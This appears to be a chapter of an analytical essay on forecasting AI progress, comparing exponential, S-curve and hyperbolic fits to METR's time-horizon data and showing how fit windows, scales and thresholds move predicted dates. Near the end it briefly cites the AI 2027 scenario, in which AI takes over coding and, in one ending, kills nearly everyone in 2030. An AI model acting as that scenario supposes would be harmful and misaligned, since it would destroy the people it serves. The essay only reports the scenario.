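where f is the fraction of the ceiling that the S-curve has reached. At 5% of its ceiling, an S-curve is exactly 5% below the exponential, and its growth rate is also 5% lower. Few series are accurate enough to show that. An analyst can't see the matching exponential either, only the one that fits the data best, and the fit absorbs part of the gap.

If a measurement may be wrong by a factor of two, a single point can't distinguish the S-curve from an exponential until f reaches a half, the inflection point. Rising from 5% to a half takes a little over four of the original doubling times, or about two and a half years for a quantity that initially doubles every seven months. Several points together can show the bend sooner, provided their errors are independent.

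METR's time horizons are a good test case. Their errors are about this large, and within a year of the first results forecasters had drawn an exponential, an S-curve and several hyperbolas through them.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt its tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that fall:

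p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, p is the probability that the agent completes it, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. This curve is also logistic, but it describes one model's results on tasks of different lengths, so it is not evidence about whether progress over time follows an S-curve.

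A model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.8 would complete about 75% of 15-minute tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability would be 11 minutes.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons. The first five rows of the table come from that release. In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake, so its later figures for these models differ somewhat (about 3 hours for GPT-5, for instance). The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

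| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
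| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR gets the intervals by resampling its tasks at random many times and repeating the fit. The intervals have usually run from about half the estimate to about double it, and they are wider for the newest models because few tasks are hard enough to test those models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those and estimated the length of the other 26. In a clarification published by METR, one of the original study's main authors admitted having no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

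Every model attempts the same tasks, so they share some of the errors, and comparisons between them are a bit more accurate than the intervals suggest. But a shared error can also make progress seem to accelerate when it hasn't. If METR overestimated the length of its longest tasks, for example, it would exaggerate the horizons of recent models much more than those of older ones.

### Three curves through one series

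The original study is Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons by release date. The result was the seven-month doubling time, though they noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. (The doubling time depends on where the fit window starts. A dashboard by Poleg, with models up to April 2026, gives 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.)

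METR reports that the exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also calls a logistic curve a poor fit, because growth in the horizon has shown no sign of slowing. That reason doesn't work, because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling would fit about as well as the exponential. METR's other objection, that early data barely constrain the logistic curve's ceiling, is sound.

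In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's older estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Kwa and colleagues had reported that a fitted S-curve had its inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

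The date implies a low ceiling of about three and a half hours, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. On the older estimates, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, so the curve was at roughly 100 minutes in between.

The hyperbolas come from *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* (2025), a forum post written soon after METR measured GPT-5. Its author expected the horizon to become infinite at some date, by analogy with quantities in physics that diverge at a critical point. The author tried five values for the formula's exponent (k in the notation used for von Foerster's curve).

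| Power, k | Horizon becomes infinite | Time from a one-month horizon to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | about a day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | about a month |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 7 months |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months |

The same data therefore gave dates two years apart. Higher powers fitted better, but the author preferred to stop at 3, partly because the corresponding powers in physics are usually close to 1. The other reason was an expectation that a model able to do month-long tasks should soon be able to do tasks of any length. So the choice among the dates rested on what the author expected a singularity to look like. (The date for k = 3 is two days after von Foerster's doomsday, as the author noticed.)

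A hyperbola approaches an exponential as k rises and t0 moves further away, so the improvement at higher powers suggested that a plain exponential might do as well or better.

### Logarithms against raw values

The case for the S-curve and the case for the hyperbola have the same flaw. In each, the analysts fitted the exponential to the logarithms of the horizons but fitted its rival to the horizons in minutes or hours. They then compared the curves by their errors in minutes or hours, which only the rival had been fitted to minimize.

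A least-squares fit is the curve with the smallest total of squared errors, so the scale determines which errors matter most. On the older estimates, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model, had a horizon of 173 minutes. On raw values, a curve that is 10% too low there misses by 17 minutes, which adds about 300 to the total, while a curve that gives GPT-4 twice its 5.4 minutes adds only about 29. The last few points therefore almost entirely determine the fit. On logarithms, missing by a factor of two adds the same amount for every model.

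gjm, a commenter on the forum post, spotted the problem and fitted an exponential to the raw values with the same code that had produced the hyperbola. The exponential's total error was 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with k = 2. The author checked, agreed completely and wrote at the top of the post that the idea had no experimental confirmation so far.

The refitted exponential has a doubling time of four and a half months. Kwa and colleagues fitted the logarithms of a slightly shorter series and got seven months. Most of the difference comes from the scale, because a fit to the raw values depends mainly on the fast growth of the latest models and hardly at all on the earlier years. So even forecasters who agree on an exponential can get very different dates.

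The comparison supports the S-curve less strongly than the scores suggest. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. They also tested a more flexible exponential model, fitted in a third way, to the agents' successes and failures on individual tasks, and its error was 2,875. That model can reproduce METR's exponential almost exactly, so its much higher error can't be due to its functional form and instead reflects its being fitted to a different target.

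They acknowledge that the comparison "is not fair" because the models minimise different errors, that their own models have more parameters, and that they tested all the models on the data used for fitting. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say that data alone cannot rule out either possibility. The version accepted by ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), although they still write in the abstract that their aim is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

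For this series, it is better to fit the logarithms of the horizons than the raw values. METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, so on a logarithmic scale they are about the same size for old models as for new ones. Fitting the raw values gives most of the weight to the newest models, which METR has measured least accurately.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale still needn't mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They estimated the relation from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes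 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so METR's line may overstate how much they improved in those two years.

*How to game the METR plot* goes further and argues that METR's formula almost guarantees a straight line whenever a new model solves one more task. The formula does convert extra successes into a multiple of the old horizon, but it can't determine how soon a better model appears, and the doubling time depends on that. (Whether horizons measure capability at all is a separate dispute.)

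### How a product of S-curves can look exponential

Ge and colleagues have a better argument than their single S-curve. They think recent growth came from two technologies. One is the base language model, which improved as companies used more data and larger models. The other is reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps, which companies began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The two multiply:

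h = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

Base capability and reasoning each follow a separate S-curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. The constants γ1 and γ2 set how much each contributes. In the fit, base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026.

They also prove a theorem about the product of any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. It holds because factors that multiply add on a logarithmic scale, so their growth rates add up. Each curve contributes a constant growth rate well before its inflection point and almost nothing well after it.

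If a trend has five components, each of which alone would double it every five years, together they double it every year. When the first component levels off, the doubling time rises to 1.25 years, then to 1.67, 2.5 and 5 years as the next three level off. Growth stops when the last one does. The first change lengthens the doubling time by only a quarter, which would be easy to miss in a noisy series, even though one of the five components has already stopped contributing to growth.

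Kurzweil's chain of technologies is similar, except that he expects new components to keep arriving. If one arrives whenever another levels off, the product can stay exponential indefinitely. In the theorem the number of components is fixed from the start, so the final plateau is an assumption, not a finding. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this. They say the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come along, and that only people who know the field can answer that.

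The theorem also predicts that growth gradually slows, whereas METR's series sped up after 2024. The fitted model allows for a speed-up because it includes reasoning as a factor that begins partway through the series. That is a reasonable description of what happened, but it makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that another such factor could appear later.

### What later models did to the forecasts

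Some evidence already counted against the single S-curve when Ge and colleagues published it in a preprint dated 9 February 2026. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, according to its log. The older estimates gave that model a horizon of 4.8 hours, well above the curve's implied ceiling, although the interval was so wide that the true figure could have been below the ceiling. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is decisive, because even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling, and switching to the larger set of tasks seems too small a change to explain the gap.

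The table compares the curves with METR's measurements. The values for the hyperbolas are calculated from the dates in the forum post, with a month counted as 167 working hours.

| Horizon in hours | Late November 2025 | Early February 2026 | 1 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | about 3 | at most 3.5 | at most 3.5 |
| Exponential refitted by gjm | 3.9 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Hyperbola, k = 2 | 6.4 | 21 | 138 |
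| Hyperbola, k = 3 | 5.0 | 10 | 19 |
| Measured | 4.8 (1.8 to 21) | 12 (5.3 to 66) | at least 16 |

In November, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 contained all four curves. In February, it was still impossible to choose between an exponential that doubled every four and a half months and a hyperbola that would reach infinity in three months. By April, the exponential looked too slow, and the best match was the hyperbola with k = 3, which reaches infinity on 15 November. Anyone choosing the curve that had fit best so far would have had decent grounds for expecting an infinite horizon on that date.

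All three of the author's preferred dates have now passed. The k = 3 curve predicted a horizon of one month in late July, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) cites an indirect estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models available in November, and argues that horizons on real work inside AI companies are far shorter. The dates for k = 4 and k = 5 are still to come, but the correction removed the reason for expecting any of these dates.

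Exponential forecasts have also missed, by being too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, describes one such miss. In January she had calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Claude Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks.

The two-component model is harder to judge. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off, so nothing published in the model's first five months could have shown which was right. In May, shortly before the two forecasts were due to diverge, METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

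On 20 November, METR published new measurements that include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The continued exponential improvement counts against a plateau in mid-2026, at least for work that a computer can check, but it doesn't show that the next inflection point is far away.

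Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the Wharton forecast first in a list of S-curves that people called too early. It accepts that every exponential ends, but argues that someone with no model of what causes a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that has run for T years has an s / (T + s) chance of ending within the next s years. Counting AI's growth from 2019 gives a 22% chance of the trend ending within two years.

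The rule needs a starting date, though, which according to the essay should be the last time the trend changed shape. If the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 was such a change, T is about two years and the chance rises to 50%.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

A fairer way to compare curves is by hindcasting, as Farmer and Lafond did with costs. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this with eight curves and four measures of ability:

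- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks

Epoch made forecasts from the early part of each series and repeated them each time it added an observation. It chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It fitted all the curves to the same data, on the same scale and with the same kind of error, which removes the flaw in the earlier comparisons.

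The slowest candidate curve was a straight line, which means ordinary exponential growth for METR's series because the series is already in logarithms. The others allowed growth to speed up. One was a hyperbola that becomes infinite, and another fitted separate straight lines to models with and without reasoning.

On three of the four measures, Epoch found strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. The best fit overall used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. That series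 also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

Ge and colleagues therefore agree with Epoch about what happened in late 2024. Epoch describes the arrival of reasoning as a move to a steeper line, while Ge and colleagues describe it as the start of a new S-curve. The test can't distinguish the two descriptions because the early part of a new S-curve looks like a steeper line.

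Newer evidence points to further acceleration at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data. Its main result, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that Anthropic's own index of its models' abilities has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period already included more than a year of reasoning models, so this would be a second speed-up. But the index covers tasks that are easy to check, growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

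Epoch AI's result has similar limits. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models on the results. Several of the accelerating curves forecast almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI says it cannot determine a growth rate. It also uses an approximate method to decide which curves are close to the best, dropping observations and checking whether the ranking changes.

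None of the eight candidate curves has a ceiling, so the test can show that growth sped up but not when it might level off. The choice of the winning curve also depended partly on hindsight, because nobody choosing candidates at the start of 2024 would have drawn a separate line for reasoning models. OpenAI did not release o1-preview until that September.

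## How the choice of data, scale and threshold moves the date

Forecasters who agree that AI's time horizon grows exponentially can still disagree by years about when it will reach a given length. They can reasonably make different choices about how far back the fit goes, which models it includes and what level of the horizon counts as the event.

### Twelve dates from one exponential

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which announced the enlarged set of tasks, gives three doubling times for the same series. The horizon doubled every 196.5 days if the fit starts in 2019, every 130.8 if it starts in 2023, and every 88.6 if it starts in 2024.

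The table extrapolates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours in February 2026, at each of these rates. The thresholds are a work-month of 167 hours and a work-year of 2,000 hours. The last two columns require 80% reliability instead of 50%. The model's horizon at 80% was only about 70 minutes, so it must grow much more to reach each threshold. METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar, and the table assumes the same doubling time for both.

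| Fit starts in | Work-month, 50% | Work-year, 50% | Work-month, 80% | Work-year, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | February 2028 | January 2030 | December 2029 | November 2031 |
| 2023 | June 2027 | September 2028 | August 2028 | December 2029 |
| 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 | November 2027 | September 2028 |

These dates are calculated from METR's figures and are not METR's own forecasts. METR calculated the doubling times in January, before it fixed a mistake in its fitting method on 3 March, but the 12-hour figure includes the fix. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% change in the horizon is about a third of a doubling, which moves the date by one to two months.

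The fit window matters much more. It moves the work-month by 13 months and the work-year by 26.

The choice of reliability threshold matters almost as much. Raising it from 50% to 80% adds 3.4 doublings, which delays each date by 10 months on the fastest trend and 22 months on the slowest. A company that checks every result might accept 50%, but one that wants to delegate a month of unsupervised work would need far more than 80%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks.

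METR's set also has no task longer than 30 hours, and a work-month is more than five times that. Every date in the table therefore depends on extending a trend to task lengths that nobody had measured when METR estimated these trends.

### Which window to trust

Fitting the window from 2019 uses the most data but assumes that the trend did not change when companies began training models to reason. The window from 2024 allows for that change but contains few models, and METR gives no margin of error for it. For the window from 2023, METR's interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, enough to move the date when models can complete work-year tasks with 50% success from April 2028 to May 2029. The windows also start at the turn of a year, which is convenient but unrelated to how companies build models.

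Trends quickly become unreliable as the window of data shortens. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that METR's data show a trend over several years but not over shorter periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, was obviously more capable than GPT-4, from March 2023, yet the intervals for their horizons overlap substantially. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 fell.

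In an extreme case from February 2026, akimakimov used the previous six months of data to estimate, in the private newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, that the horizon was doubling every 45.5 days. At that rate, it would have passed a work-month in late July.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* indirectly estimates 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models of November 2026, which allows a rough check on the windows. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to the middle of that month gives 33 hours with the window from 2019, 54 with the window from 2023 and 110 with the window from 2024. Only the longest window's result falls within the estimate, although Claude Opus 4.6 may have scored above its true level, which would make later growth look slow.

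Many readers of METR's January release preferred the shortest window. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* emphasizes the faster trend and takes it to suggest a median of three years until artificial general intelligence. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing power. Yearly rates are sensitive to the doubling time. A doubling every 88.6 days is about 17-fold growth a year, while the tenfold growth in the title corresponds to a doubling every 110 days, close to the 108.9 days METR got for the same window with its old tasks.

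### Choosing the tasks, the models and the series

The choice of tasks can change the trend. On METR's old task set, the horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023. On the new set, it had doubled every 131 days, which moves the projected date for a work-year horizon at 50% success about eight months earlier. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and calls this a natural result of updating the set without rigid selection criteria.

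METR also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them. By August 2026 it had not published horizons for the new models Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its figures as a complete record of the most capable models.

An odd choice of data doesn't always change the forecast much. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) projected METR's 80% horizons to 2030 from a trend fitted to 10 of 32 models, the ones with "gpt" in their names. This rule excludes every Claude model and OpenAI's own o3, but keeps gpt-oss-120b, a smaller model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. The resulting doubling time was about seven months, and their fit to all 32 models gives 6.8 months. The rule therefore barely affected the forecast, but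 readers need both figures to see that.

O'Neill and colleagues' choice of series is more of a problem. One of their charts shows 12 measures of AI that double or halve at regular intervals, most of them faster than Moore's law. From a database of 298 measures, they kept the 158 that an exponential fitted tolerably well, with an R² of at least 0.5 and a fairly narrow margin of error. They then dropped some less certain data and picked 12 series as representative. The chart fairly represents measures that grew exponentially, but it can't show how common exponential growth is, because the filter removed nearly half the candidates for not fitting. The fastest of the 12, the size of the smallest model that passes a certain test score, halves every 3.3 months and rests on five observations. The supplementary information describes all these steps, so readers can at least judge them.

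### Milestones that crowd towards the present

Kurzweil's chart of historical milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, raises a harder problem because someone has to decide what counts as a data point. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present. Kurzweil takes this as evidence that evolution and technology have been speeding up for billions of years.

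The usual objection to Kurzweil's line of milestones is that people remember recent events in more detail. That alone could produce the line. Suppose someone lists events at 4 billion years ago, 2 billion, 1 billion and so on, each half as old as the one before. The gap after each event is then half the event's age, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Someone who chose events the same way in 1500 would have got the same line, with the milestones crowding towards 1500.

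In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil replied by combining fifteen lists from different sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scatter more but still follow the line. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked milestones to suit his theory, but not to the objection about memory, because all the compilers were looking back from roughly the same date and could share the same bias. The lists were also not entirely independent, since Modis had collected the data behind some of the charts.

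In principle, the chart could show whether milestones are really closing in on 2045 or only seem to be because memory of older events fades. If they were closing in, the gap after each milestone would be proportional to the time left until 2045, not to the milestone's age. An event from 1990 was only ten years old in 2000 but came 55 years before 2045, so the line would flatten over the last few decades. There are too few recent milestones to tell whether it does.

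Kurzweil doesn't calculate 2045 from this chart, so its weakness hurts his general law more than his date.

### A smooth curve or a break

The date depends much more on Kurzweil's chart of 49 computing machines. The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued in *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change* (2003) that the history of computing doesn't support the steady acceleration Kurzweil saw in it. Kurzweil replied the same year that computing power had clearly grown exponentially, whatever the exact doubling time.

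That defence of exponential growth is reasonable, but it makes the date much less precise. Reaching his threshold for all human brains takes 56 doublings, so adding six months to each doubling delays the date by 28 years.

The economist William Nordhaus assembled a longer record in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He found that computing performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard of comparison. The two figures differ by 5.5 doublings. He also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, with much faster progress afterwards.

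A sudden change in growth rate and a smooth acceleration can look almost the same in past data but lead to very different forecasts. Suppose a quantity doubled every 10 years from 1890 to 1945 and every 18 months from 1945 to 2000. An analyst who fits a smoothly accelerating curve (a parabola on a logarithmic scale) gets an R² of 0.99. But on that curve the doubling time falls to 13 months by 2000 and 9 months by 2045, although the real doubling time hasn't changed since 1945. If the quantity kept doubling every 18 months, it would reach a threshold 30 doublings above its 2000 level in 2045, but the curve predicts 2028.

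Kurzweil's formula also assumes a shrinking doubling time, which brings his date for matching all human brains forward by about 18 years. The break Nordhaus found removes much of the reason to expect the doubling time to keep shrinking on schedule. It doesn't prove that the doubling time will stay constant, since another break could shorten or lengthen it.

### The same progress on two scales

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen roughly in a straight line, apart from the speed-up in 2024. METR's time horizon, plotted in hours, curves sharply upwards. The two charts show nearly the same trend, but their different axes make one look like steady improvement and the other like explosive growth.

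Epoch and METR both use a logistic formula that turns the gap between a model's ability and a test's difficulty into an expected score. Epoch measures ability in arbitrary points. METR measures difficulty by the logarithm of the time a task takes a person, so ability is also the logarithm of a time, which METR converts into a horizon in minutes or hours. A series of models that gains the same number of points every year on Epoch's scale therefore multiplies its horizon by the same factor every year on METR's.

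METR's tasks range in length from one second to over 20 hours, a span of about 16 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would require completing about 6 percentage points more of them. The horizon would double between 60% and 66%, and again between 66% and 72%.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability on a scale without units. After they stretched and shifted the scale to fit, their estimates matched the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.996, and they describe the two sets of estimates as almost identical.

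A trend reaches equivalent thresholds on the same date whichever scale it is plotted on. For example, if points measure the logarithm of hours, a straight line in points is the same trend as an exponential in hours. The date moves if an analyst fits a separate straight line on each scale, or chooses the threshold by how far away it looks on the chart.

Distances on the axis are easy to misread. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, from about 5 hours to about 12, was a little over one doubling, but measured in hours it was larger than all the progress before it. Few people would call one new model version a bigger advance than the whole previous history of AI.

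The exponential trend may come as much from the tasks as from the models. The time a person needs for a task tends to multiply as the task gets harder, so a person whose skill improves steadily can also complete exponentially longer tasks in a given time. A mathematics student can spend weeks on a problem that an expert solves in an afternoon, but that doesn't obviously make the expert dozens of times more capable.

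Hours still have a practical meaning that index points lack. A company that wants to delegate month-long projects needs to know when the horizon will reach a month, whatever the right scale for ability is. The objection is much stronger against forecasts that treat hours as a measure of general capability. O'Neill and colleagues, for instance, use a seven-month doubling time to predict that AI systems will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. This prediction follows only if a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable.

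Doublings may not be equal steps. Nguyen and Fithian found that the jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but their result affects the choice of fit window.

The time horizon doubled about every 174 days between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, then about every 97 days up to Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the earlier doublings were easy, so the real speed-up was probably larger than these figures suggest. This is a fairly weak argument for the shorter windows, because the calculation uses only three models, whose estimated horizons have wide margins of error.

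The finding is less useful for forecasting, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in step with the logarithm of human time for tasks longer than those in METR's set. Models could quickly cross another flat stretch if there is one between 30 hours and a work-month, but if the curve steepens there, even the latest dates in the table could be too early.

### How honest choices add up

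An analyst who expects AI to do a month's work in early 2027 can fit the trend to data from 2024 onward and accept 50% reliability. Another who doubts that AI will do long projects before 2031 can use the full record, require 80% reliability and set the threshold at a year's work. Both can honestly defend every one of these choices.

*False-Positive Psychology* (2011), by Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, called such choices "researcher degrees of freedom" and measured their effect in simulated psychology experiments with no real effect to find. An analyst who followed one fixed plan would find a "significant" effect 5% of the time. An analyst with four common and seemingly harmless options (choosing between two outcome measures, adding more participants, controlling for gender and dropping one of the experimental conditions) would find one about 61% of the time.

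The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken added in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013) that even when analysts run only one analysis, the result is less reliable than it seems if they would have made different choices had the data looked different. They may not notice the problem, because each choice looks natural once they have seen the data.

Trend forecasts can have the same problem, though no simulation gives an error rate for them. A forecaster whose first fit gives an implausibly late date will look for a mistake and may well find one. If the first fit gives the expected date, the forecaster is less likely to check and may leave a similar mistake in. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the original study's main authors, says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. A forecaster who does so will also underestimate how far these choices can move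 the date.

One remedy is to make these choices before seeing the result. A forecaster predicting a crossing date would write down the series, the rule for including models, the fit window, the functional form, the threshold, and the measurement that will be used to judge whether the forecast was right. Epoch AI did part of this when it chose in advance its main criterion for comparing curves. Committing in advance works best for data that don't exist yet, since anyone planning a fit to METR's series today has already seen the chart.

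Choosing the data, scale and threshold early doesn't make the choices good, and a forecaster who later finds an error should correct it, even if that means departing from the plan. When METR changed its tasks in January, it published the old and new estimates side by side, so readers could see how much of the faster trend came from the change in tasks.

The other remedy is to show the results for all reasonable alternatives. METR did this for its horizons in March 2026, after finding its fitting mistake. The table shows some of the results for Claude Opus 4.6, and how much later each would put a crossing date if the horizon doubles every 130.8 days.

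| Method | 50% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12.0 hours | none |
| Same steepness of curve for every model | about 8.4 hours | 2 months |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours | 3 months |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 3 months |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5.3 hours | 5 months |

The differences look large in hours, but none of them moves the date by more than five months, compared with a year or two for the fit window. (The calculation holds the doubling time fixed. Lowering only the newest models' horizons would also lengthen it somewhat.)

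The private-task result comes mostly from a handful of public machine-learning tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects that the gap only reflects how much a few tasks can change the result. The correction for task lengths is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out that it should be zero. METR estimates that about 80% of its researchers' guesses at a task's length are within a factor of four of the true length.

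METR also tried giving the model a perfect record on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its scores had improved. Removing the model's occasional failures on very easy tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

A forecast can list alternative methods without giving them equal weight. METR tested each method by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The version with the same steepness for every model predicted best, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is well below the headline 12 hours. Nguyen and Fithian used that version as the baseline for their study. Forecasters could compare fit windows the same way, by checking how well each would have predicted later models.

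A forecaster has to judge which alternatives are reasonable, and can narrow the range by leaving some out. The alternatives also share the same data and can all be wrong together, so the range isn't a margin of error. METR's alternatives all use one set of about 230 tasks, and METR considers the selection of those tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of its analysis choices.

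## When the model assumes the acceleration: the dispute over AI 2027

The choice of curve can move a forecast date even more than the choice of fit window or threshold. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario. In it, AI takes over all the coding at the leading AI company in March 2027, and about a year later an AI is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of the two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. The accompanying forecast gives nearly half its weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

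### How the forecast gets its dates

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when a company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Lifland also co-wrote the scenario, while Jurkovic worked only on the forecast.

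The simpler of the two models in AI 2027's timelines forecast extends METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It uses a doubling time of 4.5 months as of March 2025, between METR's seven months for the whole series and 3.5 months for the period since 2024. Jurkovic set the threshold for a superhuman coder at 1.5 months of work. Lifland thought such a coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, but he set the threshold at ten years because METR's tasks are easier than real ones.

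Lifland gave the exponential and superexponential curves a 45% probability each, and Jurkovic gave the exponential 50% and the superexponential 40%. Both gave the remaining 10% to a curve on which each doubling takes longer than the last. The table uses their central values and counts a work-year as 2,000 hours.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Date on the exponential | Date on the superexponential |
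|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

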